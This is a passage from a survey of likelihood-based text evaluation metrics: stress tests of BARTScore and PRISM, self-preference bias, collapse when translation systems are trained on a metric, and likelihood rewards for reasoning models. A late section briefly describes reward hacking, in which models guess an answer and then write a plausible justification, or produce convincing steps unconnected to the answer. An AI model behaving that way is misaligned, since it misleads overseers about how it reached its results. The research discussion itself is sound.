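Two other differences between the tasks probably help log-probability in translation. All the translations came from the same system, so their style varied less than that of the summaries in FIB. A source sentence also largely determines its translation, while an article allows many summaries. A good translation should therefore have a fairly high probability, so a low probability is a stronger sign of an error.

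Other detectors measure the connection to the source more directly. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, measured how much each source token contributed to the output. Their detector outperformed classifiers based on quality estimation and on large pre-trained models when tested on hand-checked translations from English to Chinese and from German to English. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025), a later study on reducing hallucinations, used a detector based on BLASER 2.0-QE, which estimates how similar the source and the translation are in meaning.

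### Tests from 2025 and 2026

FIB would be easy to repeat with current open models, since it needs only their log-probabilities. Newer paired tests don't necessarily use likelihood. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) also gives open models a source and two hypotheses, one of them hallucinated, but it prompts the models to identify the hallucinated one. Its results therefore concern prompted judges rather than likelihood scoring.

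*Fact over Fiction* (Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, 2026) tests log-probability itself on translation from Sinhala to English. The first test used artificial errors and measured the chance that a random false translation would be rated more suspicious than a random faithful one. This was 88.0% for the sum of log-probabilities under a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 97.2% for a detector trained on such errors. A detector trained without the source sentences still reached 85.0%, so the artificial errors left traces in the English text itself. The result for log-probability may largely reflect those traces.

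Obeysekara and Jayatilleke then had eight systems translate 1,485 real sentences. The trained detector flagged between 51 and 433 translations per system, but nobody checked by hand how many of these were wrong. The detector's scores agreed least with log-probability for the two strongest systems. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke conclude that strong systems assign a high probability to most of the errors they still make.

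Their counts don't clearly support this claim, which would be an important limitation because log-probability would become less useful as translation improves. About 55% of flagged translations were also among the 30% with the lowest log-probability, both for the system with the fewest flagged translations (28 of 51) and for the system with the most (237 of 433). The weaker agreement for strong systems may just reflect how few of their translations the detector flagged. For both systems, the other 45% of flagged translations had an ordinary log-probability, so a user who relied on log-probability alone would have missed them.

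Part of the problem may be the use of a single number for a whole text. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) keeps the log-probabilities of the 20 most probable tokens at every position and treats them as a time series. A network with 5 million parameters learns from these series which outputs contain hallucinations. In a test covering ten groups of factual and logical errors, it matched or outperformed Lettuce, a detector about 30 times its size that works from the text. A comparison with a text classifier trained on the same data indicated that HALT's advantage came from the log-probabilities and not from better training examples. The method worked for models from eight families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Token probabilities evidently contain information about errors that a mean discards, but HALT needs training data to extract it, while BARTScore and GPTScore were designed to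 avoid needing such data.

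## Tests with errors put in on purpose

In tests with real errors, such as FIB, differences in style can hide the effect of an error on the score. Researchers can avoid this by adding one kind of error to a good text. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested BARTScore, PRISM, plain perplexity and several other metrics this way.

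The tests started with texts written by people. For a German sentence with two human translations, for example, each metric scored one translation using the other as the reference. A program then damaged the texts, for instance by cutting off the end, and each metric scored them again with the same sources and references. A metric failed if its average score didn't fall. When the damage came in several strengths, the score had to fall with each increase in strength.

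The tests used English translations of 1,000 German sentences and of 100 paragraphs from Chinese TED talks, summaries of 100 CNNDM articles, and 1,000 Wikipedia passages. The Wikipedia passages have no source text, so He and colleagues tested the perplexity of each passage under GPT-2, negated so that a higher score is better.

### Common phrases and repeated endings

For one test, He and colleagues collected the most common four-word phrases in the Wikipedia data and strung them together at random. One result includes the words "on the billboard hot in the summer of for the rest of". They also tried three-word phrases.

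| Text | Score with four-word phrases | Score with three-word phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Real Wikipedia passages | −25.640 | −25.640 |
| Random strings of the 10 commonest phrases | −4.456 | −5.650 |
| Random strings of the 50 commonest | −11.640 | −19.910 |
| Random strings of the 100 commonest | −18.160 | −27.410 |

The meaningless strings scored better than real text in five of the six cases because GPT-2 can easily predict the end of a common phrase. After "in the middle", the word "of" is nearly certain. The first word of the next phrase is hard to predict, but it is only one word in four. In an invented example, the first word of each phrase has a log-probability of −4.5 and the other three have −0.5 each. The mean is −1.5, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 4.5, close to the observed value. GPT-2 relies mostly on nearby words, so the lack of overall meaning lowers the string's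 likelihood only slightly.

Repetition also improves the score. A string of 256 words contains 64 four-word phrases, so each of the ten most common appears about six times, and the model can pick up the pattern. Using 100 phrases greatly reduces the repetition, but the strings still score better than real text.

The effect did not appear in translation or summarisation. He et al. suggest that random phrases match the source or reference too poorly to score well. Real text is also much harder to outscore when the scoring model has a source. With the article as input, BARTScore-CNN gave the human summaries a mean log-probability of −1.376, or a perplexity of about 4.

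Scoring a text against its source is less effective at catching repetition. In another test, the researchers added copies of a text's last four words to its end. Thirty copies improved GPT-2's perplexity from 21.81 to 8.08. When BARTScore-CNN scored summaries given the source article, ten copies lowered the score from −1.376 to −1.486, but twenty raised it to −1.224 and thirty to −1.091. The later copies are so easy to predict that they raise the mean log-likelihood.

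All four directions of BARTScore failed the repetition test, although the recall score of BARTScore-CNN hardly changed. PRISM passed, both with a reference and with only the source. It isn't obvious why, since PRISM also uses a mean. It may have passed because its training data, which are translated sentences, contain few repeated endings.

### Cut and copied texts

Truncation, which removes part of the end of a text, should lower the score because the text loses information and often stops mid-sentence. In BARTScore's precision direction, however, the reference supports the remaining words as well as before, and the source-to-hypothesis direction has the same weakness. Both directions failed the test, and so did the F score, which includes precision. The recall direction passed because missing content makes the reference harder to predict.

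PRISM failed when given only the source and passed when given a reference. Every metric passed on the German sentences. The two human translations of these were nearly identical, so any loss was easy to detect.

For the copying test, He and colleagues submitted the whole article as its own summary. The source-to-hypothesis score of BARTScore-CNN rose from −1.376 to −0.368, which means the average token probability rose from about 25% to 69%. The recall and F scores also rose, while precision fell. BARTScore-CNN passed the test when the token log-probabilities were summed instead of averaged, as its score then fell from −82.95 to −166.25, but a sum also favours summaries that are too short.

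The table shows which likelihood metrics passed. The BARTScore results come from summaries and translations, the PRISM results only from translations.

| Damage | BARTScore, source to hypothesis | BARTScore, precision | BARTScore, recall | BARTScore, F score | PRISM, reference | PRISM, source only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated ending | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Truncation | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
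| Copied source | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Negation | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Two of these failures have little to do with faithfulness, since a copied article is perfectly faithful to itself and a truncated summary usually contains nothing false. The source-to-hypothesis score is wrong about these texts only if a user treats it as a measure of overall quality. No direction is reliable on every test. The recall direction handled truncation correctly but failed when a program changed the order of the sentences, and on several tests with missing prepositions or wrong punctuation.

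### Negation and other changes of meaning

The negation test is the most relevant to fluent but wrong text. A program negated some of the sentences, for example changing "She went" to "She did not go", and negated more of them at each step. No metric failed this test. BARTScore and PRISM also passed the tests in which a program swapped names, verbs or nouns within a text, in every case where He and colleagues ran those tests.

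In another test, a language model replaced words one at a time with other words that fitted the sentence. "A security service monitors the curfew" became "The security force enforced the laws", which is fluent but means something else. Every version of BARTScore and PRISM also passed this test.

These results are evidence for likelihood scoring, but the tests share two weaknesses with FIB's program-altered references. The damaged text keeps most of the original's wording, which is the easiest case for a likelihood score, and a program's edits can leave traces in the language. GPT-2's perplexity did not fail the negation test, even though it had no source to compare the Wikipedia passages with. Its score can only have reflected the wording, for example because negated sentences are less common or fit the surrounding text less well. A pass therefore doesn't prove that BARTScore detected a contradiction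 with the source.

In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) reduced the second problem by checking the damaged sentences by hand. They took English translations from ten languages and made a single change to each. This gave about 31,000 examples, covering 35 kinds of change. They counted how often a metric gave the undamaged translation the higher score. Critical errors include negations, opposites, and wrong names or numbers. Minor errors include spelling mistakes and missing punctuation.

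| Metric | Critical errors | Major errors | Minor errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, with reference | 98.7% | 97.5% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| PRISM, source only | 96.7% | 95.7% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| BARTScore | 95.1% | 89.7% | 79.5% | 88.2% |

PRISM with a reference was the most accurate of the 14 metrics in the study. BARTScore detected critical errors more reliably than minor ones, although one would expect the opposite from a metric that measured only the surface of a text. Some of the inserted errors sound odd, such as medication that fails to "relieve the pleasure" instead of the pain, but others are plausible, such as a consulate that opened in 1997 instead of 1979.

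Metrics are better at detecting errors than at weighting them by severity. Karpinska and colleagues compared each fall in score with the fall caused by replacing the translation with a single full stop. Across the metrics based on language models, a wrong number, which is a critical error, lowered the score by between 0.4% and 7% of that amount, while repeating a word four times, a minor error, lowered it by between 9% and 72%. So a metric can almost always rank a correct sentence above its damaged copy and still rank a sentence with a wrong number above an otherwise correct one that repeats a word.

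### Why a failed test doesn't cancel a good correlation

He et al. say their tests complement studies of human ratings. BLEU passed all of their translation tests, but it agrees less well with human ratings than several metrics that failed some of the tests.

A metric's correlation with human ratings depends on the errors that occur in the data. If none of the systems in a comparison repeats a phrase thirty times, the metric's tendency to score repetition too highly can't affect the ranking. The correlation still holds for similar texts. A stress test shows what would happen if such an error occurred, which matters when a new kind of system makes different mistakes or when developers tune a system to raise the score.

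A single clear failure on a stress test is enough to show that a metric has a weakness. The test can't show how often that weakness matters in practice, because a researcher chose the kind and amount of damage. Passing every test doesn't show that a metric is sound, either. Tianxing He and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they inserted cover real mistakes poorly, and all of their texts are in English.

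### Higher scores for a model's own text

In FIB, summarisation systems usually scored their own false summaries above the faithful references. He and colleagues tested for such a preference without planted or real errors. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on Wikipedia and had each model continue a set of passages. They then scored the continuations by negated perplexity, using unmodified GPT-2 models and OPT, a larger model from a different family.

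| Scoring model | Text by GPT-2 small | Text by GPT-2 medium | Text by GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −21.08 | −24.35 | −24.36 |
| GPT-2 medium | −23.20 | −17.48 | −19.06 |
| GPT-2 large | −22.87 | −18.56 | −15.04 |
| OPT | −24.24 | −19.08 | −17.20 |

Each GPT-2 model gave its best score to its own text. Larger models usually write better, and OPT ranked the three models' text from largest model to smallest. A developer who used GPT-2 small as the scoring model would therefore have chosen the system that was probably the worst. GPT-2 large's preference for its own text agrees with the expected order, so that result alone couldn't have revealed a bias.

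The researchers repeated the experiment with summaries, using two sizes of BART and two of T5, another family of models. Each model scored summaries given the article, as in BARTScore, and all four gave their own summaries the best score. For example, BART-base gave its own summaries −0.270 and those of T5-base −0.392, while T5-base gave its own −0.226 and those of BART-base −0.335. Models also tended to score summaries from the other size in their family above those from the other family, but not always. T5-small scored BART-base's summaries slightly above T5-base's, at −0.359 and −0.362.

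He and colleagues didn't have people rate these summaries, so the true ranking is unknown. But the scoring models gave conflicting rankings, so they can't all be right. When the fine-tuned BARTScore compared the summaries with a reference instead of the article, the bias was weaker. It ranked BART-large first but T5-base second, ahead of BART-base.

*LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) extended this to 20 scoring models based on BART, T5, GPT-2, GPT-3, Flan-T5 and a model from Cohere, using 500 articles each from CNNDM and XSum. Scoring models again tended to give higher scores to summaries from the same underlying model, especially when the two also matched in training data and size. The bias was clearest when the models scored summaries without a reference, as many researchers do when they use BARTScore to check factual consistency.

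Shared training data mattered as well as shared design. T5 models fine-tuned on XSum's one-sentence summaries gave higher scores to BART models fine-tuned on XSum than to plain T5 models, even on CNNDM articles. Most BARTScore and GPTScore versions also gave higher scores to longer summaries, which complicates the measurement because the systems in the study wrote summaries of very different lengths.

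Human ratings cover only a small part of the study, so some differences in score may reflect real differences in quality. In that part, experts rated summaries by BART and T5 almost equally, at 4.57 and 4.52 out of 5. The BART-based scoring models still tended to favour BART, while T5-based ones gave T5 higher scores than other scoring models did. Liu and colleagues advise against scoring a system with the model it is based on.

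### Perplexity as a rating for text generators

Perplexity computed without a source also penalizes short texts. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, computed GPT-2's perplexity for 2,786 texts from good Wikipedia articles. Most texts shorter than 25 tokens had a perplexity between 100 and 1,000, and longer texts had much lower perplexities. Two sentences about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 separately, but 60.6 together. This is probably because a model has little context when it predicts the first words of a text, and these words make up a larger share of a short text. Dividing by length doesn't remove this effect.

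Adding one repeat of the last ten tokens lowered the average perplexity from 412 to 36, and only 2.4% of the texts got a worse score. For smaller changes, the average can mislead. Repeating only the last token raised perplexity for 70% of the texts but lowered the average to 235, because a few extreme values dominate the mean. In a separate comparison, removing only the final punctuation mark raised the average from 169 to 280, though many readers would barely notice the edit.

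Developers still use this measure in 2026, particularly for diffusion language models, which start from fully corrupted or masked text and improve many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. The exact probability such a model assigns to a text is usually impractical to calculate, so developers generate samples and compute their perplexity under GPT-2. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) does this. Because repetitive text can get a low perplexity, it also reports unigram entropy, which measures how varied the tokens within each sample are.

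Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, show that one pair of values isn't enough. If the entropy of a generator's output falls by δ per token while its divergence from the scoring model stays the same, its perplexity shrinks by a factor of e^δ. A drop of 0.3 lowers perplexity by 26%. Developers can change the entropy with the temperature setting, which controls how strongly a generator favours its most probable tokens. Pynadath and colleagues could reverse the ranking of three diffusion models by choosing a different temperature for each, even though the entropies stayed fairly close to those of ordinary web text.

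They recommend testing each generator at many temperatures and comparing perplexities at equal entropy. Even then, there may be no single best model. Duo did best when they matched the entropy of real text, but CANDI did best when they matched its perplexity.

The method depends on unigram entropy being a good measure of variety, which Franca and Tong dispute. Their program that always prints the same list of 400 tokens had the highest entropy in their comparison, because entropy is calculated on one sample at a time. They recommend also checking how much the token at each position varies between samples, which would be zero for this program. In their own version of the common-phrase test, random strings of the 5,000 most common five-token phrases had a perplexity of 60.7, better than five of the twelve trained generators.

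Perplexity can also help locate a fault in a system. *Where Quality Breaks in Compressed Short-Text Generation* (Gavrilov, Gazzaev and Muravyov, 2026) studies a generator that works on compressed text, in which 16 codes stand for 64 tokens. Compressing and restoring existing stories raised their median perplexity under GPT-2 from 15.17 to 27.36. The generator's new stories had a median of 26.55, so most of the loss apparently came from compression rather than generation. This use of perplexity is sensible because the same model scores every stage. But GPT-2 scores a restored story without seeing the original, so a fluent story with a changed plot could still have low perplexity. Gavrilov and colleagues therefore don't treat perplexity as a measure of meaning.

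Despite these faults, perplexity can agree well with human preferences. Franca and Tong had nine people make a total of 300 comparisons of short excerpts from the twelve trained generators and from real text. Their published figures give perplexity a Spearman correlation of 0.66 with the human ranking of the generators, almost the same as the 0.67 they report for the prompted judge they recommend. Most of the disagreement comes from one model, CoBit-M, whose samples were unusually similar to one another. Perplexity ranked it first, while people ranked it ninth. Without that model, the correlation is 0.89, though 300 comparisons allow only a rough ranking.

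## What happens when systems are tuned to raise the score

A correlation study tests a metric on texts that already exist. Tuning a system to raise its score is a harder test, because the system's output moves towards whatever the metric scores highest, including texts that no ordinary system would write. An error that is rare in normal use can become common if the metric scores texts containing it too highly.

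### A metric that can translate

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that a reference-free metric is equivalent to a text generator. A translation system scores possible translations of a source and searches for the one with the highest score. A reference-free metric also scores translations of a source, so adding a search procedure turns it into a translation system, whose best output gets the best possible score by definition. Using the metric to compare other systems therefore means grading them by how closely they resemble this one. A system that translates better than the metric's own model can lose points for its improvements. Reference-based metrics are different because they use a human translation that no system has while translating.

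Deutsch and colleagues tested this on three metrics, using translations from the 2019 WMT contest and the summaries in SummEval and REALSumm. Each metric needed its own search procedure:

- For Prism-src, the researchers simply had PRISM's model translate the source. They used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step.
- COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no reference, can't generate text. The researchers took a list of candidates from Facebook's 2019 translation system and kept the one with the highest COMET-QE score.
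- QuestEval generates questions from the article and the summary and checks whether the other text answers them. Here the researchers built a summary out of the article's own sentences, adding whichever sentence raised the score most.

The tuned texts scored higher than those of all the competing systems in every language pair and both summary collections. On German-to-English translation, reranking raised the best COMET-QE score from 0.347 to 0.478. Quality did not improve correspondingly. The output tuned for Prism-src was only average among the contest systems on BLEURT, which compares a translation with a reference. The summaries tuned for QuestEval were among the worst in REALSumm on ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs.

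One German source sentence says that a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover. The German word for hangover, "Kater", also means tomcat, and the translation tuned for Prism-src reads "he has only one powerful cat". It scored −0.4 and the human translation scored −1.6, which correspond to average token probabilities of about 67% and 20%. In another example, the tuned output translated an idiom word for word as "defended with man and mouse against Mainz" and scored −0.4, while the human translation scored −4.8. That human translation is an imperfect standard, though, because it leaves out Mainz.

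The human translations also did badly against systems that nobody had tuned for the metric. In the German-to-English contest, only one system had a lower Prism-src score than the human reference. Deutsch and colleagues suspect this is because PRISM's model and the contest systems learned from similar translation data, so they produce similar wording and make similar mistakes, while human translators often write something less predictable. COMET-QE showed less of this bias. It learned from human quality ratings, including some of human translations, so it had examples of good text that doesn't resemble machine output.

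To test how closely a metric follows its own model, the researchers treated the tuned translations as references and used BERTScore to score the contest systems against them. Across systems, these scores had an average correlation of 0.95 with Prism-src and 0.92 with COMET-QE. With BLEURT instead of BERTScore, the average correlation with Prism-src was 0.86, but the correlation for French to German was only 0.16.

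These correlations are weaker evidence of harm than they appear. Good translations of a sentence tend to resemble one another, so a sound metric would also produce a fairly high correlation. Agrawal and colleagues found in 2021 that similarity to PRISM's own output did not make Prism-src rank a system higher than people did. Deutsch and colleagues reply that the bias exists even if the 2021 study found no distorted rankings. Deutsch and colleagues' study had no human ratings of the tuned texts and relied on reference-based metrics instead.

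"On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text" recommends using reference-free scores to diagnose a system's behaviour, but not as a target. For example, a developer can report a summary's perplexity as a sign of fluency, but if low perplexity were the goal, the best summariser would be the scoring model itself. The paper acknowledges that it has no alternative to reference-free scoring for faithfulness, which has to be judged against the source.

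### When the most probable translation is empty

Translation systems normally use beam search, which can miss the most probable translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a program that always finds it. Each added token lowers the sum of log-probabilities, so the program can discard a partial translation once its sum falls below that of a complete translation already found. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with an English-to-German system.

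| Search method | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 29.3 | 1.02 | 0% |
| Beam search with 10 partial translations | 30.3 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 51.8% |

The system gave its highest probability to an empty translation for more than half of the sentences. A larger system still did so for 25.8%.

An empty translation consists of a single token that ends the text. Suppose the model gives this token a log-probability of −8, or about 1 in 3,000. If the tokens of a good translation average −0.3 each, a 20-token translation totals −6 and scores higher than the empty one, but a 30-token translation totals −9 and scores lower. In the experiment, the most probable translation was empty for almost all source sentences longer than 40 tokens.

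BARTScore and Prism-src use the mean rather than the sum, which avoids this failure. Stahlberg and Byrne repeated the exact search with scores divided by length, on the 48% of sentences where this was practical. BLEU was 36.4, compared with 27.2 for exact search on the sum and 37.0 for beam search. When they instead fixed the length to that of the beam-search translation, exact search also reached 37.0. They conclude that dividing by length doesn't repair the underlying model, but by BLEU, the most probable translation of the right length was about as good as the usual output, so the failure mainly concerns length.

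### Training translation systems on a metric

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, changed the translation systems themselves. After ordinary training, each system generated 12 candidate translations per sentence, and further training raised the probability of the candidates that a chosen metric scored highest. The table shows how much the scores from several metrics had changed on English-to-German translation when the chosen metric's score peaked. A fall of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative. UniTE is another trained metric.

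| Metric used for training | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in BERTScore | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% | −177% | −574% |
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% | −107% | −435% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% | −3% | +13% |
| UniTE, with reference only | +19% | −32% | −12% | +3% |

Training translation systems to raise BARTScore made the translations much worse. Yan and colleagues tried this in six translation directions, and the other metrics fell in all of them. The German-to-English system's most frequent output was "Mallorca!" repeated many times. It produced one of two versions of this output for 278 of the 3,003 test sentences.

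Missing references can't explain this result, because the researchers used BARTScore's F score for translation into English, and that score includes a reference. The repetition fits BARTScore's failure on the earlier tests with repeated endings. Training on the recall direction instead produced fixed endings that could follow a correct translation without lowering the score, because recall doesn't penalise additions that leave the reference predictable.

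Metrics that don't use likelihood can also cause such a collapse. The system trained on BLEURT, which is fitted to human ratings, translated more than a third of the English test sentences as one of two near-identical German hotel reviews. BLEURT gave one of these reviews 0.87 even when the reference was "123". Collapse under optimisation is a risk for any imperfect metric, but the size of the risk depends on the metric. The systems trained on COMET and UniTE degraded much less, although BLEU fell for both. The collapse also took a different form than with BARTScore: the hotel reviews resembled sentences that were frequent in the translation training data, while BARTScore rewarded text that was easy to generate.

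### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Developers now use probabilities as rewards when they train models to reason with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a question, and training makes the responses with high rewards more probable. A program usually sets the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one, giving 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Some methods don't use known answers and instead reward the model's confidence in its own response.

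*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared five rewards of this type on mathematics problems, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters. One is the mean log-probability of the response, which is BARTScore's formula with the model scoring itself. Another is the product of the token probabilities. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five. Rewarding the product led to very short responses, and rewarding the mean led to repetition, as expected from the known weaknesses of each.

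The early gains and the later decline have a common cause. The formula given earlier for preference training, in which β limits how far the new model q may depart from the old model p, also applies here. If the reward is log p(y) itself, the formula becomes

log q(y) = (1 + 1/β) · log p(y) + constant

With β = 1, the training squares every probability and rescales them to add up to 1. Two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%, and after a second round about 84% and 16%. This helps if the more likely answer is right and does harm if it is wrong.

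He, Zuo and colleagues trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, with mean log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong while its confidence grew. Two of the other answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

Other measures of confidence are also fragile. Self-certainty, which rewards the model for concentrating its probability on a few tokens, was among the slowest to degrade in that study. But *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that training on it collapsed after about 200 steps, even for a model specialised in mathematics.

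### Rewarding the probability of a known answer

A different group of methods scores a reference answer instead of the model's own response. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call theirs VeriFree. The model reads a question x and writes its reasoning z. The program then puts the reference answer a* after the reasoning, in place of the model's own answer, and runs the model once over the text. The reward is

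reward = p(a* | x, z)

If only one string counts as correct, VeriFree's reward is the chance that the model would answer correctly after a given piece of reasoning. If that chance is 30%, a checker would give a reward of 1 on about 30% of attempts and 0 on the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. The average reward is the same, but VeriFree's training signal is less noisy.

Rewarding a model for how probable its reasoning makes the reference answer is like using BARTScore's recall direction, because both score the reference instead of the generated text. The reference answer is the same for every piece of reasoning about a question, so the reasoning gains nothing from being predictable itself. Smooth reasoning that leads to a wrong answer makes the reference less probable and gets a low reward, whereas a reward for the model's own confidence could be high for the same response.

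*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes the reward by averaging the token probabilities of the reference instead of multiplying them, so that one unexpected word matters less. For token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. *RLPR* also subtracts the score that the reference gets without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero.

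People checked responses to 100 questions, half of them mathematical. On general questions, a rule-based checker distinguished right from wrong responses only slightly better than chance (0.61, where chance is 0.5). A checker built on a trained language model reached 0.69, and the probability reward was at least 20% better than that. The reward had almost no correlation with the length of a response (−0.06) or with how uncertain the model was while writing it (0.06). This is direct evidence that scoring the reference avoids the usual bias toward predictable text.

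#### Gains on questions with short answers

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these rewards under the same conditions. The table combines results from the three studies and shows the percentage of correct answers, which doesn't depend on the likelihood score used in training.

| Study | Starting model | Test | Before | Likelihood reward | Reward from a checker |
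|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 67.2 | 65.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 billion | SuperGPQA | 31.0 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Average of seven tests | 40.9 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Average of seven tests | 35.6 | 42.3 | 38.5 |
| Kwiatkowski and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | MATH | 21.2 | 56.8 | 55.9 |
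| Kwiatkowski and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | DeepScaleR | 10.1 | 32.4 | 28.6 |

The likelihood rewards did at least as well as the checkers in these comparisons, and the accuracy gains are large. Optimising against these rewards did not cause the collapse seen with BARTScore. However, the models are small and the answers are mostly short. Zhou and colleagues trained only on questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens.

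The choice between probability and log-probability also matters. The results from Kwiatkowski and colleagues in the table are for log-probability, with the model always choosing its most probable next token. When they instead sampled tokens at random in proportion to probability, the Qwen model's accuracy on MATH was 44.2%, compared with 55.4% after training with a checker. Log-probability heavily penalizes a model for giving the right answer almost no chance, so the model learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer. Random sampling then picks wrong answers more often.

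More recent papers also use likelihood as a training reward. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the log-probability of the correct answer to give the model more detailed feedback than a checker's 1 or 0. *NOVER* (2025) uses the reference's perplexity and aims to extend this training to text tasks that have no reliable checker.

#### Long answers

The results for long answers are much less encouraging. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also trained models on mathematical proofs and on general instructions, most of which call for a long response. The plain probability of a long reference is practically zero whatever reasoning precedes it, so models trained with the VeriFree reward learned little or nothing about the proofs. Models trained with log-probability did learn, but their reasoning almost disappeared. For the Qwen model on proofs, it shrank from 226 tokens to about 5, just enough for the formatting.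 The reference's perplexity fell from 3.27 to 2.77, the same value as after ordinary fine-tuning without any reasoning.

The researchers found that, before training, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher log-probability for the reference, which explains the initial push towards brevity. Forcing the model to keep its reasoning made the results worse. They don't know why reasoning failed to help, but they suggest the model might be able to do the necessary work internally while it produces a long answer.

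These runs show that a model can get a good likelihood score on a long reference without useful reasoning. They measured success by the probability of the reference, not by whether the models' own proofs were correct.

#### Flawed reasoning with a right answer

A reward based on the probability of the reference answer can be high even when the reasoning is bad. If a model makes two mistakes that cancel out and arrives at the right number, the reference answer is still highly probable. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a related strategy, in which a model guesses or recalls the answer and then writes a plausible justification for it. Its analysis covers any reward that depends only on the final answer, so a checker that awards 1 or 0 has the same fault. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that rewarding individual steps doesn't fully solve the problem, because models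 can learn to write convincing steps that have no connection to the answer.

Zhou and colleagues discuss the opposite mismatch, in which the correct answer follows wrong reasoning. Suppose the reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples, but the correct answer is 6. Some earlier methods still train the model to write "6" after this reasoning, which could teach it to ignore its own conclusions. VeriFree weights this part of the training by the probability of "6" after the reasoning, so flawed reasoning has little influence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be why VeriFree did better than the earlier methods. The later comparison casts doubt on this explanation, since the log-probability reward lacks the weighting and still matched VeriFree when the models chose their most probable tokens. But the accuracy figures count only final answers, so they don't measure how often either method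 rewarded fluent but wrong reasoning.

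## Does the bias survive in judges that state a grade?

Most evaluation with language models now uses a judge prompted to state a grade. The grade is not calculated from the probability of the text, so the arithmetic that let the false profit sentence outscore the odd but true one no longer applies. However, the judge is the same kind of network, and predictable wording could still raise its grade.

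### The probability of a grade

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, designed a prompted judge that does use token probabilities, but those of the grade. The prompt describes the task and defines a quality, such as coherence. The model first writes a list of evaluation steps, which becomes part of the prompt. The article and the summary follow, and then a form with a blank for the grade. The score is

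score = Σ p(g) · g

where the sum runs over the possible grades g, usually 1 to 5, and p(g) is the probability that the model fills the blank with g. If the model gives grade 2 a probability of 0.1, grade 3 0.2, grade 4 0.6 and grade 5 0.1, the score is 0.2 + 0.6 + 2.4 + 0.5 = 3.7.

GPTScore would score the sentence "The company's profit rose 12 percent in March." using the probabilities of its ten tokens. G-Eval uses only the probabilities of the possible grades that follow the sentence. If the model gives grade 1 a probability of 90% and grade 2 a probability of 10% because the accounts show that profit fell, the score is the weighted average, 1.1, however predictable the sentence was.

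Liu and colleagues weighted the grades by their token probabilities because models often give the same grade, such as 3, to most texts and tend to output whole numbers even when the prompt requests decimals, which produces many ties. On SummEval, weighting raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. GPT-4 didn't provide token probabilities at the time, so the researchers sampled 20 grades per summary and used the share of each grade instead.

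Liu and colleagues also compared summaries by freelance writers with summaries by GPT-3.5. On average, G-Eval with GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5's summaries higher, even among pairs where people had preferred the writer's summary. The human preferences are weak evidence, because agreement between annotators was barely above chance (0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Liu and colleagues suggest that a model may use the same criteria to write and to grade. They didn't measure how probable the summaries were, so a preference for probable text is only one possible explanation for the higher scores.

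### Measuring likelihood bias

A judge has a likelihood bias if it rates probable text higher than people do and improbable text lower. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) measures this bias.

1. Compute the log-probability of each text, given its input and a description of the task.
2. Rescale the judge's scores and the human ratings to the same mean and range, then subtract the human rating from the judge's score. The difference shows how much the judge overrates the text.
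3. Compute Spearman's correlation between the log-probabilities and these differences.

A value of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the judge's overrating rises steadily with likelihood. Because the second step subtracts the human rating, a judge counts as biased only if it favours probable texts more than people do.

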